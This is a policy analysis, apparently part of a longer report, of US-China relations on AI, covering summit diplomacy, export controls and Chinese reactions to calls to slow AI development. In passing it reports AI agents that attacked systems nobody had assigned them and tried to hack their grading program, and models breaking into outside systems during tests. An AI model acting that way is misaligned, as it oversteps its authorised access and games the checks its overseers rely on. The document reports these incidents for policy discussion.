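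Bessent may still be right. The presidents spoke for about an hour, Xinhua's account is short, and Chinese readouts often leave out details. Xi's general principle is also compatible with a military rule. But both governments published the nuclear pledge in matching words after Lima, which they did not do for the much broader one after Shenzhen. The White House doesn't appear to have issued a fact sheet on the meeting either. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

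The readout's silence on chips is harder to explain by its brevity. Two days before the meeting, China's commerce and foreign ministries had attacked the new American rule on remote access. Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, but the readout doesn't mention the rule. Bessent discussed it freely on television, saying that remote access "has been curtailed". He also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The ministries evidently meant their complaints for a different audience from that of the leaders' readout, which was supposed to show that relations were good.

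The round of AI talks due in November seems not to have taken place, as neither government had announced one by early December. Officials may have met without publicity. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could perhaps count the presidents' exchange as the promised round. A quiet cancellation would be awkward for Beijing, which had announced a round "in" November, while the American wording, "by" November, allowed for an earlier date. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could explain the delay or set a new date then.

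### China and the military AI summits

If Bessent's account is true, it is more surprising because China has declined to sign the two most recent international declarations on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States endorsed its call to action, a short and general document. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed *Blueprint for Action*, which called for human judgement and control over the use of force. China sent a delegation but did not sign.

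Beijing gave little public explanation, but human control itself was probably not the obstacle. China had argued for it in a 2021 position paper on military AI submitted to a UN weapons conference, and Xi accepted it for nuclear weapons in Lima two months after the Seoul summit. The 2021 paper also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, a demand fairly obviously aimed at the United States.

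China may have objected to the forum, because two American allies organised REAIM and China prefers to negotiate such rules at the United Nations, where it has a Security Council veto and many sympathetic governments. The scope may also have mattered, because the *Blueprint* covered conventional forces, where Chinese military writers fear falling behind the United States, while the Lima statement covered only nuclear decisions. Similar reasons may explain why China has not joined the separate political declaration on military AI that Washington launched in 2023.

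Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its declaration. China and the United States were among the 50 that did not, which weakens any explanation that concerns China alone. A list of signatories can't show whether a government objected to one sentence, the hosts or the whole idea.

### What unofficial experts agreed

Unofficial talks have produced much more specific agreements. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. The first was held in Britain in October 2023, and others followed in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who later called for a Chinese safety institute, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

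In Beijing the scientists agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and should not take actions to unduly increase its own power. It should not help people build weapons of mass destruction, and it should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It also should not deceive its developers about its ability or inclination to do any of these things. The rules concern what a system does, so a laboratory could try to test for violations. The governments' shared commitment to human control of nuclear weapons does not cover any of these red lines.

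In the Venice statement, the scientists proposed that national safety authorities register advanced models, report incidents to one another and agree on "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger a prepared response. Washington and Beijing accepted a version of incident reporting two years later. There's no evidence that the scientists caused this, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told CCTV that his company had also discussed a kind of "red telephone". The governments have not agreed to register models or set tripwires.

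The scientists had an easier task than the officials because organisers invited people who already took extreme risks seriously, the signatories spoke only for themselves, and their statements did not deal with chip controls. A Chinese scientist could support all five red lines without accepting any American restriction. The published statements don't record which proposals failed or who declined to sign, so the group may look more united than it was.

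The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have dealt with more awkward matters but have produced less published material. Outsiders know them mainly through reports and a joint effort to define AI terms. Most of the argument stays private so that participants can speak freely. The talks are probably better than a public conference for testing a proposal that either government might reject. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion of the official talks that October.

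Brookings has set out several questions that the two governments need to settle for their dialogue to go well, including who should take part, how to treat open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, and how the talks should relate to controls on AI chips. Chinese diplomats raised the question about chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and neither government has publicly answered it since.

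## Chinese responses to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, and in the same essay he asked the US government to keep denying China advanced chips. Chinese diplomats, journalists, scholars and scientists all responded to the same proposal, so their views are easier to compare than usual.

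### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

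Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He did not want companies to stop training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

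Amodei's requests on China were much firmer. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his advice to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling, remote access to data centres abroad, and distillation. He expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

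The essay came days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei the same weekend. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as an opponent. President Trump rejected the idea, so the request to China came from American companies, not the American government.

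On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and described what Anthropic had already done towards them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) points out that Amodei now said little about international coordination.

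| Date | Chinese speaker | Occasion | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | A US notice about distillation | None; Amodei had not yet published |
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Amodei's essay | A cover for curbing China |
| 13 September | Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek researcher | A new DeepSeek model | Stopping alone would achieve nothing |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | A question from Reuters | No direct answer |
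| 2 December | Gao Wen, government adviser | A forum in Hong Kong | Opposed, except for certain systems |
| 2 December | Gong Ke, head of an AI strategy institute | The same forum | Evidence and markets should set the pace |

### Which ministry said what

Press reports disagree about which Chinese ministry replied to Amodei's essay. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) attributes the reply to the foreign ministry and links the commerce ministry only to the dispute over distillation.

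The original texts support The News International's account. The commerce ministry's statement, as published by 每经网, is dated 9 September, three days before the essay. In it, the ministry answers a question about the American agencies' notice on distillation, and "further proof" (又一明证) refers to that notice. The mistake probably began with Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which Stan cites. It quotes the ministry in a report about Amodei, although it notes that the ministry had spoken days earlier. Stan's article went on to accuse the ministry of treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, when the ministry was responding to three government agencies.

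The statement of 9 September shows the ministry's position just before the essay. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to contain and suppress (*eya*, 遏压) Chinese AI companies. This is stronger language than it used about remote access in November. But the ministry also said that both countries should deal responsibly with AI's risks, and offered to discuss them.

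The foreign ministry responded to Amodei when Reuters asked about both the executives' call for a slowdown and his claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. The exchange appears in the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. In a three-sentence reply, Guo called for open and inclusive development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He did not mention Amodei, chips or the slowdown.

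Journalists have nevertheless reported his answer as a refusal. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article, uses it as evidence that Xi had rejected the idea. Even Global Times was inconsistent. On 16 September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented Guo's words as a response to the slowdown. Two days later, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) presented them as a response to the claim about American security. The word "confrontation" fits the security claim better. Guo's answer leaves room for a slowdown on other terms, but he passed up an easy chance to express interest in one.

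### The case in Global Times

The Global Times editorial was much blunter. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". Over the next few days, the Global Times quoted 11 Chinese analysts in four articles. None of them defended Amodei's plan, but the newspaper chose whom to interview, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think.

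Several of the analysts suspected a commercial motive. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that talk of a slowdown suited Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public and could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". The newspaper noted that the essay appeared a day after news of the plan to raise $100 billion. It also listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including one for $45 billion and another for more than $100 billion over ten years.

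The timing is suspicious, but it could also be explained by Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's disclosure on 9 September that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The computing deals are weaker evidence, because Amodei's plan allowed training to continue and Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers however fast development proceeds.

Liu Dian, of Fudan University's China Institute, argued that audits and safety tests would hold back new companies more than established ones, which can more easily afford them. This is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on what Amodei wanted. A rule meant to prevent accidents can still protect large companies.

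In Qi's article, the analysts claimed that Americans who wanted to slow AI development and Americans who didn't shared the aim of containing China. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, while Amodei wanted to slow down without losing that edge. Both men openly wanted America to stay ahead. But their shared aim doesn't make the danger from AI imaginary, and if it is real, the dispute over whether to slow down matters a great deal.

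One of Qi's sources, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". By December, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The only evidence so far is the companies' own statements, but it counts against Ma's prediction.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has repeatedly argued that the Chinese and US governments should cooperate on AI safety despite their distrust, but still questioned Anthropic's motives. Xiao told Global Times that Anthropic was losing ground to cheap Chinese open-source models and wanted restrictions to protect its position.

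### The Hong Kong forum

Senior Chinese scientists discussed the proposals on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relay the South China Morning Post's report of the debate.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." He opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei worries about similar systems, so he and Gao disagree more about whether to slow the whole field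 because of them than about which AI is dangerous.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. That would be a problem for Gao's approach, because regulators could not reliably identify dangerous systems before they did harm. Amodei wants companies to take more time for much the same reason, though Xue doesn't seem to have recommended slowing down.

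Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation. The comparison supports his position less than it seems to, because regulators keep a new type of airliner out of service until it passes its tests. Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which would impose some of the compliance costs that Liu Dian described as a barrier to newcomers. He wanted Washington and Beijing to use their new channel to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

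According to Kanchwala, the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. That is a major concession to Amodei, who gave this as the first of his two reasons for slowing down.

### Taking the danger seriously without supporting the plan

No prominent Chinese official, scientist or company head seems to have endorsed Amodei's plan. Several people still took the danger seriously, as did the updated AI Safety Governance Framework that September. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate their technology's power and danger, because investors and officials then treat the companies as "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value. Liu still thought the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

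Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan, said that American officials were so worried about China catching up that they risked neglecting safety and long-term dangers (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Some of Amodei's American supporters would say the same, but Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing technological lead.

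An engineer's viral blog post is perhaps the most revealing Chinese text of the episode. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that run DeepSeek's models on chips, wrote about a future with superhuman AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months or a year. He wrote that even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei described a similar bind when he told CBS News that his own "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

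Liu proposed making the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do this, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the best models. He worried more about a few companies owning the technology than about people losing control of it, and a slowdown led by those companies would not address his concern about ownership.

### Whether the chip ban shows insincerity

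Many of these critics inferred that anyone who asks China for help with safety while denying it chips cannot really be worried about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's view more mildly, telling The News International that Beijing sees an irony in being asked to cooperate while losing access to computing power.

Amodei's own reasons make the combination consistent. He believes that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that verifying China's compliance with an agreement would be difficult. America's lead, which American government testers put at about six to eight months in mid-2026, limits how much it can slow down alone. If a slowdown delayed American models by a year and Chinese developers carried on as before, an eight-month lead would become a four-month deficit. Amodei wants an extra year or two,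 so he needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or for lack of chips.

Asking for both an AI slowdown and a ban on selling chips to China is poor evidence of insincerity. Someone who feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would ask for both, but so would a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors. The companies' actions are better evidence. Delaying a training run sets Anthropic back, whereas a ban on selling chips to China does it little harm and hurts some of its rivals.

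The best Chinese objection doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while "explicitly seeking to widen the US technological lead over China". Xiang treated this as a contradiction, but it is better understood as an objection to the terms of cooperation. China would have to slow its own development and go without advanced chips during the three to five years that Amodei considers geopolitically most important. Reuters reported that he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. A Chinese official could believe the warnings about runaway AI and still refuse these terms, because agreeing would mean trusting the United States with a growing advantage.

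Some who share Amodei's fears reject his terms. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, wants the United States to pause first to show China it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the negotiations fail. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never agree to permanent second place, and that Washington should use the threat of restrictions to obtain a deal that binds both countries. A restriction that China can end by reaching an agreement is easier for China to accept than one intended to widen America's lead for years. Amodei's tone may also have hurt his case. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described the country as a "grave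 danger".

Some Americans were suspicious too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, much as the Global Times editorial had. Global Times quoted Sacks and Palihapitiya because they supported its argument, but it did not invent their criticisms, so propaganda alone does not explain Chinese suspicion of Anthropic.

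Other Western critics feared the opposite. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expected Beijing to benefit from American restraint, whereas the Chinese critics expected the plan to preserve America's lead. Who is right depends largely on how much the chip controls slow Chinese developers.

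## Chinese readings compared with stated Western aims

Chinese critics of the chip controls often claim to know Washington's real aims, but American officials have described those aims in several ways. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave two different accounts within eight months, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, later gave a third.

### What officials said the measures were for

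Three weeks before the first broad chip rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that Washington's "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies no longer suited the times. Under that policy, China could buy better chips as its own improved. Sullivan said that in advanced logic and memory chips the United States now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that technology restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and concluded that Washington could use export controls to impose costs on adversaries as well as to prevent harm.

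The Bureau of Industry and Security gave more specific reasons for its chip rule of October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It adds that China was using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau did not mention AI accidents or runaway systems. It argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence research, makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons. It also wrote that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests.

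By April 2023 the emphasis had changed. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, promised "a small yard and high fence" around technology that "could tilt the military balance". He denied Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said that Washington wanted to reduce its risks, not decouple from China. The two speeches are compatible, since a country can restrict only a few technologies and still want the largest possible lead in them. But a Chinese analyst who had read the first speech would have noticed that Sullivan did not repeat his remark about the lead to this audience.

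On 15 July 2025 Lutnick explained that the United States was allowing H20 chip sales to China again because it wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips", as Quartz quotes him. This resembled the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, but its purpose was commercial. In the same interview Lutnick linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" that day and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei.

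In November 2026 BIS said the rule on remote access would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Its press notice also commits the United States to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. The notice refers to national security in general but does not mention weapons or human rights. Four days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States did not want to decouple from China. "We just need to de-risk," he said, according to AsiaOne. He also cited cyberattacks as a reason to keep America's lead, and said Chinese models were already playing a part in them.

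European leaders described more limited aims. In June 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted to keep a "limited, small set" of technologies from strengthening the armed forces of some countries of concern, rather than to secure the largest possible lead (Liboreiro, 2023). Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was discussing a different kind of measure when he defended inviting China to the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that AI does not respect borders and that there can be no serious AI strategy without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

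### The case for the controls

Defenders of the controls argue that a narrow rule would not work. If the Chinese army can obtain chips from any civilian company, Washington can keep chips from the army only by keeping them from those companies too. This military-civil fusion argument appears in the 2022 rule, and it explains why a government worried only about weapons might still restrict a whole industry.

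*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, rejects the objection that the controls pushed China to build its own chips. It argues that Beijing was already pursuing this policy, having set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. On this view, the controls made the policy harder to carry out, because China cannot reliably make the best lithography tools, memory or design software.

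FDD also argues that smuggling does not make the controls useless. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties or updates, so it is hard to build a large training system from them. The aim is to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress in advanced AI, not to stop it. The delay gives the United States time to expand supply with its allies and put its own AI to use.

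*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains why the controls might matter more over time. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But training the most advanced models depends on how many chips one laboratory can bring together. The largest American training system at the time had about 100,000, which China could match by combining cut-down American chips, smuggled ones and its own. If a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, as some experts expect, these sources will no longer be enough. A good Chinese model in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

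Chinese developers support part of this case when they say that their main constraint is a shortage of computing power. FDD predicted in September 2025 that Beijing would not let its companies come to depend on American chips, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 confirmed this. FDD's claim that DeepSeek relied on chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad is less convincing, because DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule.

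The value of the delay is harder to judge. A lead of six to eight months is small for a country with about three times as many chips, but without the controls it might have been even smaller, or there might have been no lead at all.

Defenders of the controls also describe aims that a Chinese scholar could cite as evidence of containment. FDD says that the controls keep technology from the Chinese army, but it also wants them to slow China's advanced AI in general. CSIS writes that the controls and American industrial policy together "aim to push China back as far as possible".

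### Five Chinese claims

| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The controls target China's whole economy | Partly supported: they target advanced chips and AI |
| Their scope keeps growing | Supported, with some reversals |
| Safety is a pretext | Mostly contradicted, but trade and revenue influenced decisions in 2025 |
| The AI safety institutes form a bloc | Partly supported: China is outside the network, but there is little sign of a common plan against it |
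| Dialogue is a way to extract concessions | Contradicted by the AI talks so far; true of the trade talks, for both sides |

Beijing often words the first claim more carefully than its critics suggest. Xinhua reports that in November 2026 the foreign ministry accused Washington of holding back China's "high-tech industries". There is good evidence for that. The American law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), expected the October rule to damage China's chip and supercomputer industries and thought this was "clearly the point". In 2026 Morrison Foerster described the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for both military and civilian AI.

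The United States does not appear to be trying to hold back the rest of China's economy. The record trade between the two countries in 2022, which Sullivan cited, is weak evidence for this because the controls began only that October. There is stronger evidence from 2026, when the Trump administration was trying to sell China aircraft and farm goods and was discussing tariff cuts on some $30 billion of non-strategic imports. Even the 2022 rule allowed case-by-case licences for equipment going to American and allied companies' chip factories in China, so officials objected more to Chinese ownership of advanced production than to production in China.

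Still, Chinese readers have some reason to see a wider economic aim. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan called computing a source of economic growth and a "force multiplier" for other technologies, and said that leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy was "a national security imperative". Under a definition this broad, a measure can be about both national security and the economy.

The growth of the controls is easier to establish. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether broader chip controls were warranted, and later rules broadened them. Congress may add more controls. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

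Defenders say most of these additions stop companies from evading the original rule. This is true of the controls on remote access and on the A800 and H800, which covered new ways to obtain much the same computing power. It is less true of the controls on memory and chipmaking tools, which also hold back China's own production. Even a fixed limit restricts more of the market over time, because ordinary chips improve until they exceed it. However, Washington has sometimes loosened the limit, as it did for the H200.

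American officials did not give AI safety as a reason for the 2022 rule, so it can't have been their pretext. Chinese critics more often say the pretext is national security. But the military concern looks genuine, because it is older than the rivalry over AI. In February 2015 Washington restricted four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. The chip controls have also cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, a loss Washington would be unlikely to accept for the sake of a pretext.

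The H20 chip is the best evidence on the other side. Washington stopped sales in April 2025, which is hard to explain if the chip was harmless. It later allowed them again, but magnets and a 15% share of the revenue were poor reasons to sell a dangerous chip. Officials may have changed their minds about the military risk, but the reasons Lutnick and Sacks gave on television were mostly about customers and competitors. Bessent argued in 2026 that America's lead protects everyone from dangerous models. Later critics could also cite that argument, because it would justify almost any restriction that preserves the lead.

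Sullivan's 2022 speech bears on the suspicion of a Western bloc only as evidence about American alliances in general, because he gave it more than a year before the first AI safety institute opened. He wanted the G7, a group of rich democracies, to be a "steering committee of the free world" on issues such as sanctions and energy, and he wanted the United States and the European Union to shape the rules for emerging technology, partly through standards bodies. The institutes' network did leave China out, but Britain had brought China to Bletchley despite some political opposition. WiredGov's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* reports that the former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead.

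Chinese analysts more often imply than state the suspicion that Washington uses dialogue to extract concessions. Fudan's researchers, for example, saw Bessent's safety proposals as an attempt to set global norms. Sullivan described a different purpose on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he summed up the Biden policy as to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. In such talks the United States asks China to live with the controls and offers no relief from them, which helps explain why Chinese diplomats brought up chips in Geneva. But neither the nuclear statement nor the incident channel required a concession from China that the United States did not also make.

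Good relations may even have won China a delay in restrictions. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Commerce and Justice departments said they had been investigating the company since 2024. In the trade talks, both sides openly exchange favours, and China's magnets helped it regain access to the H20.

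### Why the accounts differ

Some Chinese accounts are wrong about Western aims. The idea that Britain founded its institute to gain influence over technology, for example, doesn't fit well with Sunak's decision to invite China. The claim that Washington wants to hold back the whole Chinese economy doesn't account for the many things it is keen to sell there.

But Chinese critics have often accurately described aims that American officials later played down. Officials said openly, in speeches, regulations and interviews, that Washington wanted the largest possible lead and objected to advanced chipmaking in China, and that Lutnick hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Americans who call the containment charge paranoid have to explain these statements as well as the gentler ones. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* points out that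 the word "addicted" reminds people in China of the opium that British merchants sold there in the nineteenth century.

Chinese readings are hardest to compare with stated Western aims when Western actors disagree but people in China think they are following one plan. In July 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) protested against H20 sales and quoted Lutnick's earlier promise to stop China "using our tools to compete with us". A month later the committee (2025) proposed its rolling threshold for chip sales, with a cap on China's computing power, partly to "extend Chinese dependence" on American hardware. FDD thinks a policy of dependence cannot work. The ban, the sale and the proposed cap came from people who disagreed with one another, but from Beijing they can look like stages of one strategy.

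The Trump administration was also divided. Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting late on Megaspeed, and within days the government issued a chip rule that the Treasury had helped write. Outside government, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, told Brookings in response to Sullivan's 2023 speech that decoupling was "essential". Cass was complaining that Washington disagreed with him, so quoting him as the voice of Washington, as some Chinese readers do, misrepresents its position.

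Europe is even further from a common plan. CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update* explains that the United States worked through the Dutch government on its chip controls, which confused the European Commission's attempt at a uniform policy. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) wants Europe to reduce its dependence on the United States as well as on China. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which suggests that the allies do not yet agree.

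Chinese analysts are right that most participants in Washington's chip debate want China to stay behind, despite disagreeing over methods. But these participants have not agreed on how far behind, or for how long, so Beijing can't find out where the controls are meant to stop. Even Sullivan, writing in *Foreign Affairs* after leaving office, said that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in the technology rivalry.

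### Treating Chinese safety statements as propaganda

Western readers make a similar mistake when they assume that everything China says about AI safety is meant to deceive. Truss wanted Sunak to work with allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". If Sunak had taken that advice, nobody would have learned whether China was willing to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

CSIS shows this kind of suspicion when it discusses Chinese computing power. Beijing planned a national computing network with more than 300 exaflops by 2025, roughly a thirtieth of what CSIS credits to five American AI companies. CSIS suggests that the target may be a "calculated feint" to keep Americans from reacting. But at the speed CSIS assumes for an Nvidia H100, about 75,000 such chips would reach the target, and CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China. The target was therefore probably never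 meant to measure China's total computing power. It may have covered only the public network or counted speed in a stricter way, and either would explain the low figure without deception.

A reader who expects deception from China can make any Chinese statement fit that view, by treating a modest target as a trick and an ambitious one as a threat. Some Chinese scholars similarly see containment both when Washington bans the sale of a chip and when it allows it, and no evidence could prove either view wrong.

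TC260, the standards committee, keeps revising its warnings in a Chinese-language guide for Chinese developers, which would be odd if Chinese statements on safety were made only to impress foreigners. It is still reasonable to doubt those statements, since a non-binding warning is easy to issue.

Disagreement inside the Chinese government can also look like dishonesty. TC260's warnings and the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" probably differ because engineers writing a technical guide and diplomats answering a question about an American company have different jobs, much as the US Treasury and Commerce departments do. A suspicious American might instead conclude that one of the two was lying. But just as Sullivan could fear Chinese missiles and also want a technological lead, a Chinese official could fear losing control of AI and also want more say over global AI rules.

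## The security dilemma and the theory of reassurance

The United States and China each misread some of the other's aims, but correcting these mistakes might not end their rivalry over AI. Since about 1950, scholars have argued that two states can frighten each other into an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Whether this describes the United States and China matters because restraint can calm a frightened government but embolden an aggressive one.

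### How self-defence frightens others

The American political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it acquires power to protect itself. This makes the other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since no group can feel entirely safe, they keep competing for power.

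The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar problem in 1951 but put more weight on psychology. Butterfield's "irreducible dilemma", as Booth and Wheeler explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), is that leaders cannot enter into the other side's fear. They know their own aims are peaceful and find it hard to see how anyone could sincerely doubt it. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), Butterfield thought leaders could never overcome this distrust, but Herz disagreed.

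Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what another state is doing, and then decide whether to deter or reassure it. The government never has enough information, because most weapons can serve more than one purpose and nobody can fully know what another leader is thinking. A mistake can create hostility that neither side wanted, if the government was too suspicious, or leave it open to coercion, if it was too trusting.

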